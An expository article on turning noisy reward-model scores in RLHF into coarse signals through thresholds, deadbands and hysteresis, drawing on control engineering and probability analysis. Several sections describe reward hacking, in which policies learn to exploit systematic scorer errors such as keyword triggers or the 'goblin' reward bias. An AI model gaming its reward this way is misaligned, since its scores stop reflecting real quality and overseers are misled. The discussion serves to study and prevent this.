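# Thresholds, deadbands and hysteresis for noisy reward model scores in training

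## Reward scores, noise and the rules that make scores coarse

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model gives each one a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are continuous, so one answer may get 0.31 and another 0.34. Part of that gap may reflect quality and part may be error, and training responds to both.

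One remedy is to discretize the scores by replacing each continuous number with one of a few levels before training uses it. Using two levels is called binarizing. Engineers have long handled noisy measurements in a similar way in thermostats and electronic switches. Some of their devices have a single cut-off, and others have a neutral band in which nothing happens. Devices with hysteresis have two thresholds and keep their last output while the input is between them. Researchers have tried cut-offs and neutral bands in language model training. The one known method there named after a hysteresis circuit does not store its last output and is actually a neutral band.

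### How a reward model gets its scores

The training data are usually pairs. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item i a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 and assumes that a judge picks i over j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), lets the score r take any value, positive or negative, and turns the formula into

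P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The reward model itself is a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. Training lowers the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the model's predicted probability for the annotator's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it leads by 3, they are 95% and 0.05. If the rejected answer leads by 1, the loss is 1.31. The loss never reaches zero, so if the data always favors the same answer in a pair, training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The usual data format also has no label for "equally good", so when an annotator picks arbitrarily between two good answers, the choice is recorded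 as a preference. This is one way a reward model can end up giving different scores to answers of equal quality, an error that later sections treat as oversensitivity.

When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) therefore fit the data equally well, where C(x) is any constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the answers to one prompt 4 and 5, and the answers to another −3 and −2. A cut-off at zero would pass both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second, although nothing in its training shows that the first pair is better. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted the median score of several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x), so they added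 a small penalty that pulls the two scores of each training pair towards a sum of zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as labels for factual accuracy, do not have this problem.

Reward models also score on different scales, so a band that suits one can be useless for another. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated two scores as equivalent if they were within 10 of each other for two Skywork reward models, and within 0.08 for ArmoRM.

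Some developers prompt a general language model to act as a judge instead of training a reward model. They give it a rubric and a scale, such as 0 to 100. The judge's scores contain a kind of noise that an ordinary reward model's scores do not, even though the scale looks absolute.

### How a policy learns from the scores

The language model in training is the policy, written π. In each round the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program then works out an advantage A for every answer, which measures how much better the answer scored than some baseline, and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

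A × ∇ log π(y | x).

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely. The update moves in that direction if the advantage A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of A sets the length of the step. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer can reduce the variance of the update without changing its average.

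Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and which most of the experiments discussed later use, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

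All answers in a group share the prompt, so subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant C(x). The division puts every group on the same scale, whether its scores were far apart or nearly equal. This affects noise in ways that need a separate calculation.

Most RLHF training also includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from its starting model. The policy then maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ starting model),

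where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are and λ sets the price. The penalty limits how far a policy can go in pursuit of a wrong score. It does not correct the score, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, and it also holds the policy back where the score is right. Developers who train models for reasoning often switch it off entirely, according to Lambert.

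### Rescoring noise and fixed error

"Noise" in a reward score can mean two things, and most disagreements about whether coarse scores help turn on which one a writer has in mind. If the same answer goes through scoring several times, the kth score is

sₖ(x, y) = q(x, y) + η(x, y) + εₖ.

Here q is the score the answer deserves, εₖ is rescoring noise, which changes from one scoring to the next, and η is fixed error, which repeats for the same text. Averaging n independent scorings divides the standard deviation of the rescoring noise by √n, so nine scorings reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.1. Averaging does not reduce the fixed error, because it is the same in every scoring.

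Prompted judges produce a lot of rescoring noise because a language model normally samples its words, and therefore its scores, from a probability distribution. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten scores per answer at temperature 0.7, a moderate degree of randomness, and found that they varied. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, where even a small fluctuation changes the ranking. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that judges had low agreement with themselves on both summaries and multi-turn conversations.

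A common remedy is to set the temperature to 0, so that the judge always picks the most likely word, but this does not always work. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, ran a judge at temperature 0 on transcriptions of tables, and repeated scoring still did not reproduce its rankings.

An ordinary reward model, by contrast, does not use randomness to compute its score, so the same text gets the same score every time. Rescoring noise appears only if someone introduces it, for example through dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. Viswanathan and colleagues leave dropout on at a rate of 2% and score each answer four times to estimate how uncertain the score is. When they averaged the four scores, the result was no better than the raw score at separating good answers from bad ones while treating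 equally good ones alike. This is what one would expect if most of the error was the same each time an answer was scored.

Retraining is another source of variation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed. On familiar data, the reward models' accuracy varied by about one percentage point or less in most cases. But when two reward models from different pretrained networks scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. This disagreement is noise that partly cancels when a developer averages several reward models, but it is a fixed error for a policy trained against only one, because that model's errors stay the same throughout the run. Averaging helped in these experiments but did not remove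 errors common to all the reward models. Policies still wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for summary quality.

Essay grading shows the same limit. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judge models score 2,377 student essays repeatedly. One or two scorings were enough for a judge to meet the usual standard for self-consistency, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Sunkavalli writes that repetition "sharpens a biased number", meaning that it makes a judge's score more precise without removing the bias. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports self-consistency and agreement with human raters separately for this reason.

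In training the difference matters even more, because the policy adapts to the scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that mark an answer right or wrong. It similarly divides errors into random ones, which are unrelated to what the answer contains, and systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. In one experiment it summarizes, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test when the reward was flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the share of arithmetic tasks solved at the first attempt ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time. The kind of error affected the outcome more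 than its frequency did, although random errors can also do serious damage, as when a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped.

An error can be fixed, recurring each time the same text is scored, without being systematic, which requires a pattern across texts. A policy seldom writes exactly the same answer twice, so a fixed error with no pattern would look random during training. Fixed error is dangerous when its pattern is simple enough for the policy to learn. Viswanathan and colleagues assume this kind of error in their theory, where the noise term is a learnable function of the prompt and the answer.

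When a policy learns such a pattern, its score rises without any improvement in what the score is meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The creature words became more frequent during training, and at nearly the same relative rate in answers where nobody had asked for the personality. Averaging ten scores for each answer would not have removed this kind of preference. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

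### Four rules on one series of scores

Let s be a score, τ a cut-off and δ > 0 the half-width of a band around it. The four rules that recur from here on are:

- Clipping: output s, but replace anything above c by c and anything below −c by −c.
- Threshold: output +1 if s > τ, otherwise −1.
- Deadband: output +1 if s > τ + δ, −1 if s < τ − δ, and 0 in between.
- Hysteresis: output +1 if s > τ + δ, −1 if s < τ − δ, and in between repeat the previous output.

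With c = 0.5, τ = 0, δ = 0.25 and a hysteresis rule that starts at +1, a short series of scores gives these outputs:

| Score | Clipping | Threshold | Deadband | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −0.6 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Clipping touches only the two extreme scores. It protects training against outliers and leaves every small fluctuation in the middle as it was. (PPO and GRPO also "clip", but what they limit is how much the probability of an answer may change in one round, not the score.)

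The threshold reverses its output four times in six steps. If the series is one quantity measured repeatedly, this is chattering, which is rapid switching caused by noise moving the signal back and forth across the threshold. If an answer's average score is 0.05 and rescoring noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the answer scores below zero in 40% of scorings but below −0.25 in only 7%, so the deadband seldom turns it into a −1. Outputs can still flip at the deadband's edges. An answer that averages 0.25 gets 0 half the time and +1 the other half, but this flip changes the output by one level instead of the two levels between −1 and +1.

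The deadband has a mixed effect on fixed error. If a certain word adds 0.1 to any answer's score, an answer at 0.05 moves to 0.15 and gains nothing, while an answer at 0.2 moves to 0.3 and gains a whole level. The incentive to use the word therefore disappears for most answers but grows for those just below an edge.

A neutral output can still lead to an update. The deadband's six outputs have a mean of 1/6, so if they were a GRPO group, the three neutral answers would fall below the mean and training would make them slightly less likely. For neutral answers to have no influence, the trainer has to apply the band to the advantages, after subtracting the baseline, or drop those answers from the update. Some deadbands ignore small scores but leave scores outside the band unchanged, so 0.3 stays 0.3 and the large scores don't become coarse.

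Hysteresis reverses only twice, the fewest of the three coarse rules, but it turns the score of −0.1 in the second row into +1 and the higher score of 0.1 in the fifth row into −1. This is not a defect in a thermostat, which follows one temperature through time and is meant to switch the heating less often. If the six scores belong to six different answers, however, the rule has rewarded a worse answer and punished a better one because of their order. Starting the rule at −1 would change the first two outputs to −1. Using hysteresis in training therefore requires a definition of "previous", and a group of answers sampled together has no natural order.

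### Bands around a cut-off and bands between answers

The deadband in the table is a band on scores, so an answer is neutral if its score lies close to the cut-off. A band on differences instead treats two answers as tied if |r(x, a) − r(x, b)| ≤ ε. Researchers use words such as "margin", "tie" and "neutral zone" for either kind, but the two bands can classify the same pair differently. Suppose δ and ε are both 0.25. Scores of 0.2 and 0.3 tie under the band on differences, but the band on scores maps them to 0 and +1. Scores of −0.1 and 0.2 are both neutral under the band on scores, but they differ by 0.3 and so do not tie.

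For an ordinary reward model, the band on differences has a clear advantage because the arbitrary constant C(x) cancels. A band on scores needs a cut-off that changes with the prompt. In the simplest of their comparison methods, Viswanathan and colleagues use the median score of the answers as the threshold, which always splits the answers roughly in half, even if they are all equally good.

Ties between scores within ε of each other are not transitive. With ε = 0.25, a score of −0.1 ties with 0.1, and 0.1 ties with 0.3, but −0.1 and 0.3 are 0.4 apart, so they do not tie. Training requires one number per answer, so someone has to split such a series into groups, and any split separates two answers that were nearly equal.

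A band on score differences also doesn't help when the score carries too little information. Kim tested one outside training, in a loop where a model repeatedly revised its transcription of a table from an image and a judge scored each version. The rule replaced the accepted version only if a later one beat its score by at least a set margin. Both datasets had better versions for the judge to find, but no margin improved on the first attempt in both. On one dataset, the only margins that did no harm were those that accepted no revisions.

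## What control engineering shows about deadbands and hysteresis

In a thermostat or an alarm, a threshold on a noisy measurement determines when something switches on or off. In an adaptive controller, which keeps adjusting its own settings while it runs, a threshold can also determine when the adjusting stops. Language model training is more like the adaptive controller, because each score changes the policy that generates the next answers. But thermostats and alarms are simpler, and the drawback of a second threshold is easier to see in them.

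### One threshold or two

A comparator is a circuit that outputs a high voltage if its input is above a reference and a low voltage if it is below. If the input rests exactly on the reference and each sample carries independent noise, the output changes on half of all samples, however small the noise is. Reducing the noise narrows the range of inputs that cause this repeated switching, called chattering, but does not eliminate it.

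The Schmitt trigger, which Otto Schmitt invented in 1934, reduces chattering by feeding part of the output back to the input. In one common version, the input passes through a resistor R₁ and the feedback through a resistor R₂. While the output is high, at +V, the feedback helps keep it there, so the input has to fall to −(R₁/R₂)V before the output switches. While the output is low, at −V, the input has to rise to +(R₁/R₂)V. If V is 10 volts and R₂ is ten times R₁, the thresholds are −1 and +1 volt. Between them, the output depends on which threshold the input crossed last, a form of memory that the language model training method named after the circuit lacks.

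If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 volts and the underlying input is zero, only 2.3% of samples lie beyond the threshold that would switch the output. The output therefore switches about once in 44 samples, compared with every second sample for the comparator. With thresholds at ±1.5 volts, it switches about once in 740 samples.

A gap between thresholds also slows the response to real changes. If a noise-free input rises by 0.1 volts per millisecond, a Schmitt trigger with thresholds at ±1 volt switches 10 milliseconds later than a comparator set at zero. In a thermostat, a wider gap also lets the temperature move further from the target. Suppose a house warms by 4 °C an hour with the furnace on and cools by 2 °C an hour with it off. A thermostat that turns the furnace on at 18 °C and off at 22 °C starts it eight times a day. Thresholds of 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C keep the house within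 half a degree of 20 °C, but the furnace then starts 32 times a day.

### The trade-off in industrial alarms

Chattering is a safety problem in industrial plants because a repeating alarm can hide a more important one. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, cites a survey in which oil and gas, petrochemical and power plants averaged 36 to 54 alarms an hour, against a recommended maximum of 6. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in ten minutes.

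A common remedy is to raise the alarm at one limit and clear it only at a lower one. Alarm engineers call the gap a deadband, but the alarm keeps its previous state inside it, so in the terms used here the rule is hysteresis. Adnan, whose thesis builds on papers written with Iman Izadi and Tongwen Chen, models such an alarm as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. In normal operation, a measurement exceeds the raising limit with probability p₁ and falls below the clearing limit with probability p₂. During a fault, it exceeds the raising limit with probability q₂ and falls below the clearing limit with probability q₁. The model then gives

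false alarm rate = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

missed alarm rate = q₁ / (q₁ + q₂)

expected delay = [p₁q₁ + p₂(1 − q₂)] / [q₂(p₁ + p₂)].

The false alarm rate is the share of normal operation during which the alarm is on, and the missed alarm rate is the share of faulty operation during which it is off. The delay is the average number of samples between the start of a fault and the alarm.

In Adnan's main example, normal measurements have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and faulty ones have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. (The thesis gives 2 as the variance of the faulty data, but its tabulated delays match a standard deviation of 2.) The model gives these results for five possible alarms:

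| Alarm rule | False alarm rate | Missed alarm rate | Expected delay (samples) | Times raised per 1,000 samples of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit at 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 1.0 | 250 |
| One limit at 3 | 0.13% | 69% | 2.2 | 213 |
| Raise at 2, clear at 0 | 4.4% | 24% | 0.97 | 120 |
| Raise at 3, clear at 1 | 0.16% | 50% | 2.2 | 154 |
| Limit at 2, three samples in a row to raise or clear | 0.004% | 50% | 13 | 36 |

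If an engineer starts with one limit at 2 and adds a clearing limit at 0, the alarm repeats about half as often during a fault and misses about half as much of it. But the false alarm rate nearly doubles, because the alarm still goes off by mistake about 22 times in 1,000 normal samples and each false alarm now lasts longer. To prevent false alarms, the engineer has to increase the limit that triggers the alarm, which more than doubles the delay. A single limit at 3 would prevent them equally well with the same delay, so the benefit of clearing at 1 is an alarm that stays on for more of the fault and repeats less.

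A very wide gap can make the delay look better than it is. With the raising limit just above 2, Adnan calculates that widening the gap from 1 to 4 shortens the expected delay from 1.00 to 0.54 samples. The clearing limit is then near −2, which normal measurements seldom reach, so the calculated false alarm rate is 49%. The delay is short because the alarm is already on in about half of cases when the fault begins.

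The last row of the table shows a delay-timer, which waits for several samples in a row before it changes the alarm's state. It nearly eliminates false alarms but is slow to detect faults, because only half of the faulty samples exceed the limit and getting the required three in a row takes 14 samples on average. Plants can combine deadbands and delay-timers. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of an industrial communication standard, describes alarms with a separate deadband for each limit and delays before they switch on or off.

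All these figures assume that successive samples are independent and that the engineer knows both distributions, usually from plant records. They also assume that a fault lasts long enough for a late alarm to be useful.

### Parameter drift and the dead zone

An adaptive controller starts without knowing some property of the machine it controls and estimates it during operation. Noise can then do lasting damage, because an error in one measurement changes how the controller acts later. Sanei and French, in *A Comparison Between Two Robust Adaptive Controllers*, analyze a system whose simplest case is

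dx/dt = θx + u + d.

Here x is the deviation from the target, θ is an unknown constant, u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance. If θ were known, the action u = −ax − θx, with a > 0, would cancel the unwanted term and pull x back towards zero. The controller uses an estimate θ̂ instead and updates it by

dθ̂/dt = x².

To see why this works without a disturbance, take V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/2, which combines the deviation with the error in the estimate. Differentiating V gives

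dV/dt = −ax² + xd.

If d is zero, V keeps falling until x reaches zero. With a disturbance, V is certain to fall only while |x| is greater than |d|/a. Closer to the target, the update may move the estimate away from the true value.

Since x² is never negative, the estimate θ̂ can only rise. Sanei and French prove that under a constant disturbance it rises without limit, which control engineers call parameter drift. Adaptation would stop only at x = 0, but the disturbance immediately pushes x away from there. Once θ̂ is large, x is close to d/θ̂, so the estimate grows roughly as the cube root of 3d²t. With d = 1, it is about 14 after 1,000 units of time and 144 after a million.

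The drift is easy to overlook because x keeps getting closer to zero, but it causes trouble if the disturbance suddenly reverses from d to −d. The rate at which the controller changes its action then jumps by 2|d|(a + θ̂). With a = 1 and d = 1, the jump is 2 if θ̂ is still zero but 290 if it has drifted to 144. Sanei and French use such a reversal to prove that this controller's worst-case cost, which includes how fast its action changes, is infinite.

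The classic remedy is to stop adapting whenever noise alone could explain the error. Narendra and Peterson (1981), in *Bounded Error Adaptive Control Part II*, worked this out for a broad class of linear systems. Let k be the list of the controller's adjustable settings and k* the correct settings. The error used for adaptation is

e = (k − k*)ᵀζ + v,

where ζ is a list of known signals and v is the effect of the disturbance, which never exceeds a known bound v₀ in size. With a small safety margin m > 0, the update rule is

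dk/dt = −eζ / (1 + ζᵀζ) if |e| > v₀ + m, and dk/dt = 0 otherwise.

The dead zone is the range of errors in which nothing changes, a deadband applied to learning. Suppose v₀ is 0.2. If the error is 0.5, its real part must be between 0.3 and 0.7, so the error has the right sign and the update reduces the distance between k and k*. If the error is 0.1, its real part could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so an update might go the wrong way. Outside the dead zone, the squared distance between k and k* changes at the rate −2e(e − v) / (1 + ζᵀζ), which is negative because |e| is greater than |v|.

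Narendra and Peterson prove that all the settings and signals then remain bounded and that the total time spent adapting is finite. The proof requires knowing some of the system's structure in advance, such as its order and gain. Peterson and Narendra published the result in a journal the following year, in *Bounded error adaptive control* (1982). The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a version for controllers that update in separate steps, as a training program does.

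In their simulations, a disturbance to the system oscillated between −4 and 4. Without a dead zone, and with no other input to the system, the output error tended to zero while the settings drifted, growing without bound. With a dead zone, the settings reached constant values in a finite time. The settings also stayed bounded without a dead zone when the system received a sufficiently varied input, because the errors contained enough information to correct the settings. Drift is mainly a danger when there is little left to learn and the noise continues.

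*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the dead zone as ordinary gradient descent that pauses while the output error is below the noise bound. It compares this with early stopping, which ends training when the loss on separate validation data starts to rise. Both methods stop the updates before the parameters start fitting noise, but the dead zone uses a bound chosen in advance instead of validation data to decide when to stop.

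### Choosing the size of the dead zone

A dead zone that is too small loses its guarantee, though it may not fail completely. If d = 1, a = 1 and the true θ is 0 in Sanei and French's example, the safe dead zone covers |x| ≤ 1. With a zone of 0.1 the estimate stops near 9, and with a zone of 0.01 it stops near 99, so the drift ends only after the estimate has moved far from the true value. These figures depend on the disturbance being constant. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2025) notes that, in general, a dead zone by itself provides only local robustness, meaning that it works for a limited range of starting conditions and disturbance sizes.

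If the dead zone is too large, the controller stops learning too early. Narendra and Peterson write that this generally leaves larger errors in both the output and the settings. These errors may remain even if the disturbance disappears.

The right size is also hard to calculate, because v₀ depends on unknown properties of the system as well as on the disturbance. Narendra and Peterson calculated a bound of 4.87 for their simulated system. A dead zone of 5 kept the settings constant, as the theory guarantees, but so did a dead zone of 2, which left a smaller output error. They found that calculated sizes were generally larger than necessary and suggested estimating the bound while the system runs.

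Another weakness is that the rule uses only the current error. A vibration that swings between −2 and 2 spends a third of its time between −1 and 1, so a dead zone of that size would keep interrupting adaptation even though the vibration was twice as large as the limit. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) therefore uses a running average of the squared error and freezes the settings when the square root of that average falls below a limit. In tests on a beam clamped at one end, the settings drifted and vibration control got worse when adaptation continued after the vibration had died down. With the running average, the settings stayed bounded and the vibration remained low.

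Adaptation can also chatter, or switch rapidly on and off, when the error is at the edge of the dead zone. Some engineers add hysteresis so that adaptation stops at an inner boundary and resumes only at an outer one. Unlike the basic rule, this version must keep track of whether adaptation is on or off.

Projection and leakage also limit drift, but without ignoring small errors. Projection keeps the settings inside a fixed range. Sanei and French show that a dead zone performs better than projection in the worst case if the engineer knows a bound on the disturbance but has to allow a very wide range for the settings. Leakage continually pulls the settings back towards a fixed point, and the KL penalty in language model training works similarly. Paredes Salazar and Goel list leakage's drawbacks as slower convergence and possible bias in the final settings.

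### Which assumptions hold for reward scores

A deadband that works as a dead zone could prevent GRPO from updating the policy on small score differences. When all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, those differences are mostly error, but GRPO still turns them into advantages. A dead zone's output depends only on its current input, so the answers can come in any order. The results on thermostats and alarms apply more naturally to a sequence, such as a policy's average score over successive training steps, than to the separate answers in a group.

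In an adaptive controller, zero error means that the machine is doing what it should, but in GRPO, zero advantage only means that an answer scored the same as its group's average, and every answer in the group may be bad. A deadband can therefore stop training on a prompt because the answers have similar scores, even though the model still has a lot to learn.

The alarm calculations assume that noise is independent from one sample to the next, which is reasonable for rescoring noise but not for fixed error. The dead-zone proof allows any disturbance below the bound, including a constant one, so a deadband could also protect a policy from fixed error if the error stayed below that bound.

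But a policy can make the error larger. Suppose a favored word adds 0.1 to an answer's score each time it appears, and the deadband ignores differences of up to 0.25. Using the word once has no effect on training, but an answer that uses it three times scores 0.3 higher, which exceeds the deadband. If the policy samples such an answer, training will make it more likely. Narendra and Peterson's proof rules this out by assuming that the disturbance stays below v₀ whatever the controller does.

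*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) studies machines with fast dynamics that the controller's design left out. These dynamics respond to the controller's actions, so the resulting error depends on the controller. The paper finds that the error equations contain two parts with infinite gain, meaning there is no fixed limit on how much they can amplify a small input. *A Dead-zone Based Filter for Systems with Unknown Parameters* (Cao and Annaswamy) separates measurement noise from disturbances in the system itself, and shows that an estimator with a dead zone can recover the true parameters when the measurement noise is bounded. Rescoring noise is similar to measurement noise, while a fixed error that the policy can learn to exploit is closer to the problem that Rohrs and colleagues studied.

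A developer can estimate rescoring noise by scoring the same answers several times. If each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.14, and a band of ±0.28 covers about 95% of the differences between equally good answers. No finite band covers all of them, because a normal distribution has no maximum, so the strict guarantee becomes probabilistic.

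A developer needs a separate standard, such as careful human ratings, to estimate the fixed error, and the estimate may become outdated as the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the sample. Karafyllis and Krstic's control scheme avoids the need for a known bound by combining a dead zone with a gain that increases only while the system is too far from its target, so the controller becomes as strong as the disturbance requires. The engineer must still know in which direction each control input acts. In training, the equivalent would be knowing that a higher score means a better answer, which stops being true once the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

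## Mathematical analysis of thresholds and deadbands

A dead zone's guarantee holds only if the engineer knows a bound on the error. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, under a similar bound, a single threshold can turn a noisy reward score into a perfect one. Changing the proof's assumptions one at a time shows when a threshold helps, when a deadband is safer, and when the raw score is better than either.

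### Two kinds of scoring error

The prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several right answers, because the tournament has several events. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. The reward model scored two equally good answers 18 points apart and ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

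Two measures separate these errors. Let u(a) be the true quality of answer a, r(a) its score, and ε a tolerance within which two scores count as tied. Discriminative ability and specificity are then

D(ε) = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b))

Spec(ε) = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b)).

Oversensitivity is 1 − Spec(ε). With a tolerance of 3 points, the eight answers in the Wimbledon example give a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. Reward model benchmarks mostly use pairs in which one answer is better, so they measure discriminative ability but not oversensitivity.

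### Why raw scores reach at most 5/6

The theory assumes that quality comes in whole-number classes and that the score is

r = s·u + d + η,

where s is the spacing between classes, d is a constant for the prompt and η is a fixed error. The error is equally likely to lie anywhere between −s/2 and s/2. Take two classes, bad (u = 0) and good (u = 1), set d to zero and measure everything in units of s. Bad answers then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good answers between 0.5 and 1.5. These ranges do not overlap, so D(0) is 100%. But Spec(0) is zero, because two continuous scores are almost never exactly equal.

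For larger tolerances, let T be the difference between the errors of two answers. T lies between −1 and 1, and values near zero are the most likely. For any z from 0 to 1, the probability that T exceeds z is (1 − z)²/2.

A good answer leads a bad one by 1 + T. The lead is no more than ε if T is at or below −(1 − ε), which happens with probability ε²/2. Therefore

D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2.

Two equally good answers differ by T alone. They are more than ε apart, in one direction or the other, with probability (1 − ε)². Therefore

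Spec(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². Its slope, 1 − 3ε/2, is zero at ε = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6. A threshold at 0.5 gives every bad answer 0 and every good answer 1, so both measures and their average equal 1 for any tolerance below 1.

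The threshold performs better because it uses the value of each score, while a tolerance uses only the difference between two scores. A bad answer at 0.4 and a good one at 0.6 differ by 0.2, while two bad answers at −0.4 and 0.4 differ by 0.8. No tolerance classifies both pairs correctly, but a threshold at 0.5 does.

The limit of 5/6 also depends on the amount of noise. In this model the errors fill the whole space between the classes. If they ranged only from −0.25 to 0.25, the scores of equally good answers would differ by at most 0.5 and the scores of unequal answers by at least 0.5, so raw scores with a tolerance of 0.5 would also be perfect.

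The average of specificity and discriminative ability also doesn't measure how much a policy can learn from a score. A reward that gives every answer the same number has a specificity of 100% and a discriminative ability of zero, for an average of 50%. Raw scores with zero tolerance have the same average, although they rank every good answer above every bad one. A policy could learn a lot from the raw scores but would learn nothing from the constant reward.

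### Normally distributed errors

In an appendix, Viswanathan and colleagues replace the bounded error with a normally distributed one. Some bad answers now outscore good ones, so even the best threshold makes mistakes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error, ρ = s/σ the class spacing relative to it, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For raw scores,

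D(ε) = Φ(ρ(1 − ε)/√2) and Spec(ε) = 2Φ(ερ/√2) − 1.

For a threshold halfway between the classes,

D = Φ(ρ/2)² and Spec = 1 − 2Φ(ρ/2)Φ(−ρ/2).

The appendix proves that the threshold has the higher average for every ρ and every tolerance from 0 up to 1. These formulas give the following values, where the last column uses whichever tolerance suits the raw scores best:

| ρ | D, raw scores at ε = 0 | D, threshold | Spec, threshold | Average, threshold | Best average, raw scores |
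|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 48% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| 2 | 92% | 71% | 73% | 72% | 68% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 96% | 89% |

When the noise is as large as the class spacing (ρ = 1), the threshold's advantage is small, and its average is only 3 points above a constant reward's. The threshold gives the good answer the higher label in 48% of good-bad pairs, gives both answers the same label in 43%, and reverses them in about 10%, while raw scores reverse 24%. A tie may be better or worse than a ranking that is right three times in four, depending on how training uses the scores, which the average does not account for.

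The advantage over the best raw tolerance dips to about 1.2 percentage points when ρ is near 1.2 and then grows again. It shrinks towards zero as ρ becomes very large, because the raw scores are then nearly perfect.

### Misplaced thresholds

All these results put the threshold halfway between the classes. The proof shows that a perfect threshold exists under bounded noise, but a developer still has to find it for every prompt, without knowing which answers are good.

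Suppose again that the errors are bounded and that the threshold lies t class spacings from the mean of one class. Two answers from that class get different labels with probability ½ − 2t², or never if t is at least 0.5. When the threshold is at the class mean, equally good answers get different labels half the time. Comparing raw scores with a tolerance of 0.5 separates such answers 25% of the time. A threshold separates answers from the class whose scores it divides less often than this only if it lies within about 0.15 class spacings of the halfway point between class means.

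A deadband reduces the damage. The next table compares a threshold with a deadband that extends 0.25 class spacings on each side of the same cut-off. Bad answers have a mean score of 0 and good answers have a mean score of 1.

| Cut-off | Threshold: two good answers get opposite labels | Threshold: good answer ranks above bad | Deadband: two good answers get opposite labels | Deadband: one good answer is neutral and the other is not | Deadband: good answer ranks above bad |
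|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 37.5% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
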